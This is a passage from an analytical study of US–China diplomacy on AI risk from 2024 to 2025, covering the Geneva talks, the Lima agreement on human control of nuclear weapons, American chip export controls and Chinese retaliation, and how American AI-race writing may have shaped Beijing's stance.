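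China's complaint takes up one sentence of its statement, in which the delegation set out its *yanzheng lichang* (stern or solemn position) on American *xianzhi daya* of China in AI. *Xianzhi* means restriction, and *daya*, which Chinese diplomats often use about American policy, means holding someone down. Geopolitechs translated the phrase as "restrictions and pressure", and CGTN as the harsher "restrictions and repression". "Restrictions and suppression" is probably closest.

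The sentence does not mention chips. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, linked it to the chip controls and to Biden's August 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese AI. Reuters had reported days before the meeting that Washington was also considering limits on China's access to the most advanced American AI models. Chips were very likely the main grievance, and people who attended remember it that way, but Beijing worded its protest to cover every American restriction on its AI industry.

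The statements also show that both sides brought grievances. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or stalled over unrelated issues. He does not attribute the grievances to either government, but the best-known American accounts of Geneva treat China's protest as the reason the meeting went badly and rarely mention that Washington also brought a complaint.

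### Technical experts and diplomats

McGuire and Singer contrast the American technical experts at Geneva with the Chinese diplomats, who were intent on discussing chips. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a "mismatch" that turned the discussion to politics and trade. These accounts all date from 2026, when the two governments were about to restart the talks or had just agreed to, and the writers were advising Washington on how to handle the talks.

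Four people who attended the meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as "academic, almost theoretical" and soon turned to export controls. The newspaper did not give their names or nationality, but they described the meeting from the American side. Their accounts are better evidence than the think-tank papers, though they were also given two years later.

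Accounts of the meeting differ. Singer and the newspaper's sources remember an American delegation that wanted to discuss the most extreme risks of AI. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military applications, which seems doubtful because neither country's defence ministry appears on the lists of participants. The newspaper reports that the US delegation's high hopes were "abruptly dashed", but American officials had told reporters days earlier not to expect results. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the meeting produced nothing significant but writes that both sides identified "critical areas of risk that required further work", so the Chinese delegation may have done more than complain.

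The description of the American team also needs qualifying. Chhabra is a lawyer and Center a historian, and both had made their careers in national security policy, though they may well have brought engineers. The Commerce Department contained both the new US AI Safety Institute, which tested models, and BIS, the office the Chinese delegates were complaining about. Neither government disclosed which part of the department had sent people, so the Chinese delegates may have been meeting with BIS itself.

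China's internet regulator had required companies since August 2023 to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public, so it had more practical experience of approving models than any American agency. But the list of bodies that attended doesn't show whom they sent. Ministries often send staff from their international departments, and the head of a Chinese delegation usually does most of the talking in a formal meeting. China also had no obvious counterpart to the US AI Safety Institute until it set up a similar body in February 2025.

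When China held AI talks with Britain in May 2025, the foreign ministry again led the delegation, and the science ministry, industry ministry, state planner and internet regulator again attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). China seems to staff such talks this way normally, so the make-up of the Geneva delegation was probably not a snub to Washington. But the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department chaired the British talks, while the head of its North America department had chaired the American ones. An official who manages the overall relationship with the United States spends much of his time protesting about sanctions and export controls. China may have brought people who understood AI to Geneva but had the meeting led by someone whose main concern was American policy. If so,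 the American accounts were wrong about who was in the delegation but largely right about how it behaved.

Chinese delegates do not seem to have published accounts, so nearly everything known about the conversation beyond the two statements comes from Americans. Chinese commentators were more positive about the meeting, though they had not attended either. The experts in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) said that China was open to cooperation and that American "hegemony" undermined it. In *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*, Peng (2024), who directs a research centre on Asia in China, called the meeting "a good beginning" and thought it showed common interests.

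### Whether Beijing believed in the risk

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders were not as "AGI-pilled" as Americans, which suggests a cause of their reluctance largely separate from chips, rhetoric, bargaining or distrust. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, and many American companies were trying to build one. Beijing was more interested in using existing AI in factories and services. Sullivan thought that talk of losing control over an extremely capable system therefore seemed "a bit abstract" to the Chinese.

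If he is right, lifting the chip controls would have removed a complaint from the Geneva meeting without giving the Chinese much more to say about runaway AI. Milder American language would not have helped much either. Evidence that the danger was real, such as a model that could do serious damage, would have mattered more.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its risks as they claimed. He says that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different goal. The newspaper adds that China has often presented itself as the weaker party in negotiations and won concessions that way. This is close to the bargaining explanation, in which China is partly feigning indifference to the risk.

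China's earlier conduct partly supports both Remler and Sullivan. Six months before Geneva, China had signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, so its government had at least considered the idea. But China could have signed a declaration with 27 other countries without anyone in its foreign ministry being worried about that harm. Remler's evidence is mostly about engineers and company leaders, while Sullivan was describing the political leadership. Both could be right if the engineers were worried and the officials sent to Geneva were not.

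### Why there was no second round

Sullivan met Wang Yi near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a video call between military commanders and a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions next steps on AI safety and risk but no second round, so only China, supposedly the reluctant side, announced more talks.

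At the same meeting Wang urged Washington to end its "suppression" of China in trade and technology, and said that national security needed clear limits in economic matters. He did not publicly make the second round depend on this, although "an appropriate time" is vague enough that it could include an unstated condition. He also asked for what his ministry called a "correct perception" of China, and said that Americans should not assume it would seek hegemony as past great powers had. If threat rhetoric explains China's reluctance, we would expect more complaints like this one about how Americans think and talk. But Wang was speaking about the whole relationship and did not connect the point to AI.

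The commanders held their call within two weeks, but the second round of AI talks did not happen while Biden was president. Neither government seems to have given a public reason. Timing explains part of the delay. Geneva had taken six months to arrange after Woodside, and at the same pace a second round would have fallen in late February 2025, a month after Biden left office. Beijing also had little reason to hurry before the US election on 5 November, since a new administration might drop whatever Beijing had agreed with the old one. By January, the US side was at least partly responsible for the delay. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they "didn't seem particularly interested".

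China was more willing to attend meetings on AI that year than to endorse written commitments. A week after the Geneva talks, it took part in an AI summit in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement, in which governments agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks. At another meeting in Seoul in September, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint" for responsible military use of AI. China sent a representative but did not endorse the blueprint, though it had endorsed a similar call in The Hague in February 2023.

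Washington had tightened the chip controls between The Hague and Seoul, so this change fits the weaker version of the controls explanation, that restrictions make China warier of accepting limits but not of attending meetings. But the evidence is thin. The blueprint was more detailed than the earlier text, and about 30 other governments at the conference did not endorse it either, most of which had no dispute with Washington over chips. China was also willing to endorse documents at the United Nations, where it preferred to discuss AI. It co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries develop the technology.

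### Lima

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump's election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's account of the meeting included the same commitment.

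China had been slow to agree to this. Martina and Hunnicutt reported that the State Department had pressed China and Russia to match American declarations on the subject, and The Diplomat observed in May 2024 that China had so far remained silent. Press reports before the Woodside summit had predicted a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, but none appeared. Sullivan writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, partly because agreeing to it meant publicly differing from Russia, which had opposed similar wording in international bodies.

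AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing the agreement. But if the negotiation took more than a year, it began no later than the Woodside summit, six months before Geneva. The Geneva meeting may still have helped it along. A week after the meeting, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore research school, proposed human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for future talks.

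The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not stop either country from using AI to detect an incoming missile, analyse intelligence or recommend a response. A leader with ten minutes to decide might depend heavily on such a system while remaining formally in control. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to confirm that it is keeping the commitment. AI Safety in China reports that Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, later proposed extending the commitment to other nuclear powers and adding more detailed rules for assessing and controlling risk. He considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

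Lima matters here mainly because the chip controls were fully in force. Biden repeated, in nearly the same words as at Woodside, that he would keep American technology from undermining American security. Xi objected that a great power should not pursue "small yard, high fences", Sullivan's phrase for strict controls on a limited range of technologies. Beijing also had good reason to expect more controls soon. News agencies had been reporting American plans since the summer, and Chinese companies had been stockpiling the memory chips that the new rules would cover. Xi still agreed to the nuclear sentence, so the controls did not make agreement on AI risk impossible, even between the two presidents.

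How useful Lima is as a guide to other agreements depends on how much China gave up there. McGuire thinks it gave up very little. He calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", because he can think of no other military capability in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. On his view, Lima is a poor guide to agreements that would slow China's own AI development, and those are the agreements a chip shortage should make Beijing most reluctant to accept. MacCarthy and Schonander also play down the bargain, writing that the two governments negotiated over the timing and context of the announcement, not over whether to follow the policy.

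Sullivan disagrees about how hard the Lima agreement was for China. He argues that no security agreement with Beijing is easy, and notes that this one created a difference between China's position and Russia's. China had also broken off nuclear arms control talks with Washington that July over US arms sales to Taiwan, so it was returning to a subject it had recently refused to discuss. Even so, a government can strain its relations with Moscow without giving up any computing power. Sullivan's evidence shows that the agreement took effort, but McGuire is right that it did not limit China's AI development.

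The Lima agreement fits poorly with the bargaining explanation. China got no chips in return, and Biden, with two months left in office, was in a poor position to promise any. A government that wanted talks mainly as a way to obtain technology might have saved the concession for Trump. China may not have needed anything in return because it gave up nothing it wanted. That is a reasonable reply, but it implies that bargaining over chips affects only commitments that would hold back China's own AI. Washington and Beijing agreed on no such commitment in this period. Singer said that Washington rejected a trade of chips for safety in 2024, but it is unclear from that remark what China would have offered.

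### The last controls of the Biden administration

On 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the Lima meeting, BIS announced its largest set of chip measures in more than a year. It added 140 entities to the Entity List, most of them Chinese companies that make chips or chipmaking tools. It also restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the foreign direct product rule to equipment made abroad with American technology. Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, were exempt.

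The most important measure for AI was a licence requirement for high-bandwidth memory, which consists of chips stacked on top of each other and placed beside a processor so that it can read data very quickly. BIS restricted any stack that could move more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre it covered. This threshold applied to every type then in production. A typical stack moved about 819 gigabytes per second and covered roughly 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre.

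The new rule exempted memory that was already packaged with a processor, so Chinese companies could still buy the H20 with its fast memory attached. But Chinese chipmakers could no longer buy the same memory separately for their own processors. The rule therefore mainly hurt Huawei and other Chinese designers of AI chips, who depended on South Korean suppliers.

MOFCOM replied the next day. It banned, in principle, exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as certain synthetic diamonds, and it promised stricter checks on graphite. It also barred exports of anything on China's list of dual-use goods to American military users. This was an escalation, because since 2023 exporters of gallium and germanium had needed a licence, which they could sometimes get. American government geologists had estimated the month before that a complete Chinese ban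 on the two metals could reduce US output by $3.4 billion.

MOFCOM also warned companies in other countries not to pass the banned materials on to American buyers. This was China's version of the foreign direct product rule, but it was harder to enforce because gallium from China looks the same as gallium from anywhere else. On the same day, four Chinese industry associations called American chips unreliable and advised their members to buy elsewhere. A week after the American announcement, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia.

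As in 2023, Beijing responded to trade restrictions with its own. It did not withdraw from the Lima statement or announce an end to the AI dialogue. But no second meeting had been scheduled for it to cancel, so its restraint is only weak evidence that it wanted to keep the dialogue separate from the trade dispute.

On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office, BIS announced the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained under a presumption of denial. Most other countries could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 790 million per country through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,840, so the limit was equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s. Buyers could exceed it by meeting American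 security conditions. One aim of the rule was to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries or renting them in data centres there.

The rule also controlled some AI models for the first time. A model's weights are the numbers set in its training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. BIS required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models unless their developers had already published them. It said such models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber attacks. American officials had wanted to discuss such dangers in Geneva. A Chinese official who already suspected that safety was a pretext for restrictions could now point to one that Washington had justified on safety grounds. MOFCOM called the rule another abuse of export controls and said China would protect its interests.

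Two days later, BIS announced that it was adding Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, to the Entity List for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu had been the only mainland Chinese company among the 16 that made voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to assess their most advanced models for severe risks. The military charge was unrelated to those promises, and BIS may have had good grounds for it. But The Diplomat had argued after Geneva that China might win access to advanced chips by demonstrating a credible commitment to AI safety, and Zhipu, which had gone further than any other Chinese developer in making such commitments, had now lost access to American technology.

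## 2018 to 2025: American writing on an AI race and how China read it

Americans wrote a great deal in these years about why China must not lead in AI, and Chinese officials could read nearly all of it. According to the words explanation, this writing made Beijing reluctant to talk about AI risk. The explanation is more convincing if it rests on what the writing said about American motives than on the offence it gave, because governments regularly negotiate with people who have insulted them. Beijing could see from chip rules what Washington was prepared to do, but not what it hoped to get from a meeting about safety. Some of the best-known American texts described safety agreements as something for the United States to arrange once it was far enough ahead to set the terms. A Chinese official who believed them would have had good reason to be wary of an invitation to discuss AI risk, even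 if China had been free to buy every chip it wanted.

### Two papers on the dangers of race rhetoric

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined talk of an AI race before there were any AI chip controls whose effects could be confused with those of the rhetoric. The two Cambridge researchers finished the paper in November 2017, four months after China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. They considered the risks of an actual race and of merely describing AI development as one. A race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and makes conflict between rival governments more likely. Talk of a race can have the same effects, because people who think they are in a race behave accordingly. The paper was short and conceptual, and there were no official AI talks to study when it was written. Cave and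 Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's own stated ambitions.

The "missile gap" is a well-known Cold War example of this. In the late 1950s American politicians and air force officers warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful, but by then the United States had begun a build-up that eventually gave it about a thousand. The Soviet Union spent the rest of the 1960s catching up.

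By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had become more critical. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argued that the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remained one. A race requires both sides to be trying to win, and he thought China was not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

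He suggested that the fiction could do harm in two ways. First, much as in the 2018 paper, if AI is too powerful to let a rival have it, then getting there first matters more than getting there safely. Second, some people in both countries expect superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, within a few years, while others see AI as an important but normal technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this difference would make agreements unstable, and asked whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if the decision-makers had held vastly different ideas of what the bombs could do. The Geneva talks seem to have had this problem, since Americans who were there remembered the Chinese side treating runaway AI as almost theoretical. Politer language would not have resolved that disagreement about the technology.

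His evidence is mostly about China's plans. In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. China's leaders had not made it a national target, and there was no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on getting AI into ordinary industries. The government had also made no concerted move to centralise control of the country's computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require.

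These findings are not independent, because the Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work. Others have reached a similar view, including Arbel and Tokson (2026) in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. None of these writers could easily rule out that the chip controls are part of the reason China does not appear to be racing. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power made little sense for Chinese companies because they had fewer advanced chips and less money. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and it is hard to know what they would have tried with as many chips as OpenAI.

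Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is completely right about China, that shows the American claims were mistaken, not that they discouraged Beijing from talking. He and Loke mention the winner-takes-all narrative as an obstacle to cooperation, but they also list several government actions. Chinese institutions were left out of the international network of AI safety institutes, and Washington had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its trade blacklist. They add that some American experts blame the export controls.

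### What the threat narratives argued

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as its chair. Its final report in March 2021 warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" and that the United States was badly prepared. It called for much more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. But the commission also advised Washington to affirm publicly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Biden and Xi agreed to something very similar in Lima in 2024.

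The writing became more dramatic after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024, a few weeks after the Geneva talks. He expected AI to match human AI researchers by about 2027 and then to speed up its own development until it far surpassed people. He thought a country that got there even a few months early might gain a decisive military advantage. He wrote that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake", a line that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes. He wanted the United States to protect its laboratories from Chinese spies and to build enormous data centres at home.

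Aschenbrenner wanted a lead over China partly because he took the danger of losing control of AI seriously. A large enough lead would let American developers slow down at the critical moment and use part of it to make their systems safe. Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues find this plan unclear. It seems to assume that China would not go to war to stop an American superintelligence, and that Washington could afterwards either intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses.

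This is the essay's most important passage for the explanation that threat rhetoric made China reluctant. It proposes holding safety talks with China after China has lost the AI race, when Beijing would have little to bargain with. McGuire says Chinese strategists regard arms control as a contest between great powers, and officials who already held that view could have found clear support for it in this passage by an American author.

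Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Most of it is about curing diseases and ending poverty. In a shorter part on peace and government, he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would develop powerful AI quickly while keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its AI for military superiority and offer the benefits to countries that joined. Transformer describes the plan as asking authoritarian countries to convert to liberal democracy or face a stronger military. That description is somewhat harsher than the essay, which says that adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing with democracies and accept the benefits.

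Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting period in which democracies had the upper hand, as they seemed to when the Cold War ended. For the Chinese Communist Party, 1991 is the year the Soviet party lost its country, and Chinese officials have studied that collapse for decades to avoid repeating it. The phrase was very unlikely to persuade them that an American AI company had only safety in mind.

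His second essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, came out in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones at a low reported cost. Many people concluded that the chip controls had failed. Amodei replied that costs had been falling at about that rate for years and that DeepSeek's achievement made the controls more important. He expected the strongest models of 2026 or 2027 to need millions of chips. If China could get that many, he argued, the two countries would be roughly equal in AI. Otherwise, the United States and its allies might take a commanding and perhaps lasting lead. He wanted to deny China military dominance, but not to keep its people from the scientific and medical benefits of AI. Anthropic made a similar argument in a May 2026 paper.

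*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Schmidt wrote with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, appeared in March 2025. That January, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", but the strategy also warned about the dangers of racing. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the three men warn that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival, and they compare such a race to Russian roulette. They opposed a government crash programme to build superintelligence because other countries would have every reason to sabotage it. They thought this threat of sabotage could restrain both Washington and Beijing. They wanted both governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and the United States to track chips closely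 and make more of its own.

The proposals differ a good deal in what they would leave China. Aschenbrenner and Amodei hoped for a decisive lead, while Hendrycks and his co-authors thought that pursuing one could start a war. A reader of them all in Beijing might reasonably have concluded that Americans had not decided what they wanted. But the most alarming advice also had support close to government. On 19 November 2024, three days after the Lima meeting, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

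The dates fit poorly with the explanation that threat rhetoric made China reluctant. *Situational Awareness*, both of Amodei's essays and *Superintelligence Strategy* all came out after the Geneva talks, so they cannot have caused the Chinese delegation's behaviour there. Xi and Biden reached the Lima agreement five months after *Situational Awareness* and one month after the first of Amodei's essays. If American rhetoric damaged the Geneva talks, it must have been earlier writing, which was generally milder, or speeches by American officials.

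### From research papers to chip rules

American writing may have affected the talks indirectly, by helping to produce the export controls. Much of the early research on restricting AI chips came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in 2019. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation also funds the publication Transformer, which discloses this in its article on CSET's influence.

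Saif Khan, a researcher at CSET, argued for controls in two steps in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021). The United States and its allies would first refuse to sell China the machines and materials needed for advanced chip factories. They controlled nearly every important stage of chip production, and lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, gave them especially strong leverage. China would then have to keep importing its best chips, so the allies could decide who got them. Khan wanted them to refuse chips for Chinese military AI, nuclear weapons design and mass surveillance, but to "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses".

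BIS followed the first half of this advice in October 2022 but not the second, since its rule also covered commercial customers. Khan had also warned against acting alone where buyers could turn to other suppliers, and against controls that went further than security required. He thought either would hurt American companies and make Chinese retaliation more likely. He named gallium as one of the materials Beijing might withhold, and MOFCOM restricted it two and a half years later.

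One short part of Khan's paper deals with AI itself. He proposed that governments track sales of the chips used to train advanced models and cut off anyone found to be developing AI "unsafely or unethically". The foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to chips made abroad, would be the simplest and most powerful way to do this. Khan feared that careless developers would push others to lower their own standards. He presented control over chips as a tool of AI safety more than three years before the Geneva talks. A Chinese reader could think that American safety policy and chip policy were closely related without being especially suspicious, because an American researcher had explained how they fitted together.

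Khan also suggested that Washington could offer to drop the stricter versions of the controls if China ended its subsidies to chipmakers. He was writing about trade and did not mention AI talks, but he clearly thought the United States could negotiate over chip controls. Chinese officials later treated the controls as negotiable, an assumption that some Americans shared.

Schmidt's commission gave similar advice two months after Khan's paper. According to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, the commission wanted Washington to agree with Japan and the Netherlands on a "presumptive denial" of licences for the most important chipmaking equipment. It aimed to keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. It also wanted the president to issue an executive order setting out principles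 for technology controls. One of these principles, in NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, was that controls should not replace investment and innovation. The government again went further than its advisers, and by September 2022 Sullivan had rejected a lead of a couple of generations as too small.

Several of the people behind this research had joined the government by then. Transformer, citing a Wired investigation, traces the work on the controls to a group who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, founded CSET and sat on Schmidt's commission before advising Biden on technology. Ben Buchanan also went from CSET to the White House, and Khan took a job at the National Security Council. Tarun Chhabra, who had also worked at CSET, joined the council too. He later led the American delegation in Geneva, where Chinese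 officials protested about the technology restrictions CSET had argued for.

The researchers' effect on policy is less clear. Washington had used export controls against ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, before CSET published any work on chips, and had worried about China's military for decades. Some tightening would very likely have happened anyway. The researchers probably had more effect on its form. The October 2022 rule relied on bottlenecks in chip production and on the computing power needed to train large models, both of which CSET had studied in detail.

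CSET helped to design the controls, but it also published criticism of the race rhetoric that went with them. *Mainframes* argued that the arms-race narrative "obscures more than it reveals" about which uses of AI deserve priority. In a study of media coverage, CSET researchers warned that a competitive narrative could undermine international work on testing and safety.

The hope of beating China to AGI seems to have become more important in the White House after October 2022. Transformer quotes Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every move by Biden's team "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes most of Washington as having come to believe that whoever builds something like AGI first wins. This belief may well have influenced the last of Biden's export rules, especially the diffusion rule, but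 it cannot be the main reason for the first, which came out before ChatGPT.

The indirect route therefore gives American writers a limited share of responsibility for the controls, but it does little to support the explanation that threat rhetoric made China reluctant to join AI risk talks. If Chinese officials objected to the rule without having heard of Khan's paper, they were reacting to the rule and not to the paper's wording. Softer language from researchers in 2024 would not have removed the rule, which BIS had issued in 2022.

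People who helped make the export controls have also shaped opinion about whether the controls did any harm. McGuire thinks China's complaints about chips are largely a bargaining position. He reminded a House subcommittee that he had worked on export controls in government (McGuire 2025, *Protecting the Foundation*). He knows the subject better than most of his critics, but he has an obvious interest in concluding that the controls did not damage the talks. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has warned about race rhetoric since 2017, likewise has an interest in finding that the rhetoric did damage them.

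### What Chinese officials answered

Chinese officials pay attention to what Americans say about their country. In June 2022 the foreign ministry published a long rebuttal of a speech on China by Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, listing 21 falsehoods it claimed to find in it. The ministry probably thinks such statements matter. But Blinken was speaking for the United States government, unlike Aschenbrenner and Amodei.

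The Chinese statements about Woodside, Geneva and Lima all object to American restrictions, and none names an American researcher, company or essay. Xi's complaint in Lima about "small yard, high fences" came closest to answering a text. Chinese officials knew the phrase from Sullivan, but two researchers, Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, had recommended the approach in 2018 to argue for restraint. When Xi used the phrase, he was objecting to the policy it had come to name.

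In March 2024, two months before Geneva, the foreign minister Wang Yi used the phrase about AI. He said that fencing off the technology would be a historic mistake and would weaken humanity's ability to deal with its risks. This is about as direct a statement as Beijing has made that restrictions hinder cooperation on safety, and it is about Washington's actions. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 objects to something closer to an idea, the drawing of "ideological lines" to keep other countries from developing AI. Amodei's coalition of democracies would be a good example, but China published the initiative a year before his essay. China was therefore responding to others, most likely the Biden administration, which often described its foreign policy as a contest between democracy and autocracy.

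The absence of names is only weak evidence that the essays had no effect. A foreign ministry normally answers other governments, and attacking a private author would draw attention to him and suggest that he mattered. Chinese leaders also get much of their information from unpublished internal reports, some written by scholars who follow American debates for state research institutes. An essay could change how such a scholar interprets Washington, and therefore what he tells his superiors, without anyone quoting it. Public attacks on an American text would not prove much either, since state media can quote an extreme passage to support a position Beijing already holds.

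Chinese readers also had a reason to discount American writing about a race. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns that race rhetoric and lobbying can create the competition they describe, but it also points out that their intended audience is American. Companies used the Chinese threat to argue for contracts, cheaper energy and lighter regulation. Transformer repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a secret AGI project and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. Analysts in Beijing could have concluded the same about much of this writing, and so treated it as evidence of American lobbying more than of American intentions.

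More direct evidence comes from people outside the Chinese government. Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025, just as the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This suggests that race language could matter even if it doesn't offend Xi or his diplomats, because it could weaken the Chinese experts who would otherwise urge them to cooperate. Ng makes a related complaint, that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

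The Shanghai remark is the best evidence that threat rhetoric made China reluctant, but it is one comment by an unnamed person, repeated by an American critic of the race narrative. It also concerns a government document that set out policies as well as using hostile language. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, had been less specific in Paris that February. She said that relations between the two countries were getting worse while the science advanced, and that this was harming their ability to manage the risks together. She could have been referring to chip rules, speeches or Taiwan.

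Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, is a clearer case. He left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025 and wrote that the company's statements about China, which it had called an adversarial nation, accounted for about 40 percent of his decision. So an AI company's statements could alienate a Chinese expert interested in AI. But Yao was not advising Beijing on whether to meet the Americans, and he moved to another American company.

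Schmidt's experience points the other way. He had chaired the commission that called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and had helped to write a strategy, published in March 2025, that discussed sabotaging Chinese AI projects. That July, he spoke at the World AI Conference, which the Chinese government helps to organise, and called on the United States and China to work together to keep AI under human control. The hosts must have known what he had written when they invited him, though they may simply have thought it useful to have a famous American on the programme.

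## January 2025 to May 2026: looser chip sales and no official talks

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Over the next sixteen months, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China better chips than Biden had allowed, but kept describing AI as a race that America must win. Easing the chip controls should have made China more willing to discuss AI risk if the controls had caused its reluctance, but not if American rhetoric had.

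This is only a partial test, because Washington tightened some controls while it eased others. American and Chinese experts and former officials who met in Beijing in October 2025 agreed that Trump had generally continued Biden's policies on the digital economy, including limits on some AI chips, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025). The official AI channel also stayed closed, so Beijing had few chances to show whether it would use the channel.

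### The H20 ban and its reversal

Trump's officials first tightened chip export controls. On 9 April 2025 they told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and five days later they said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to a company filing quoted by TipRanks. The requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's fast memory, its fast links to other chips or a combination of the two. Officials said they feared that Chinese buyers would use such chips in a supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion and that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308.

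On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew Biden's diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have burdened American companies and downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". China gained little directly, because it had faced a presumption of denial before the rule and still did. BIS also warned companies that day about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and the possible consequences of letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. MOFCOM accused Washington of undermining the tariff truce the two governments had announced on 12 May, and threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce the guidance on Huawei.

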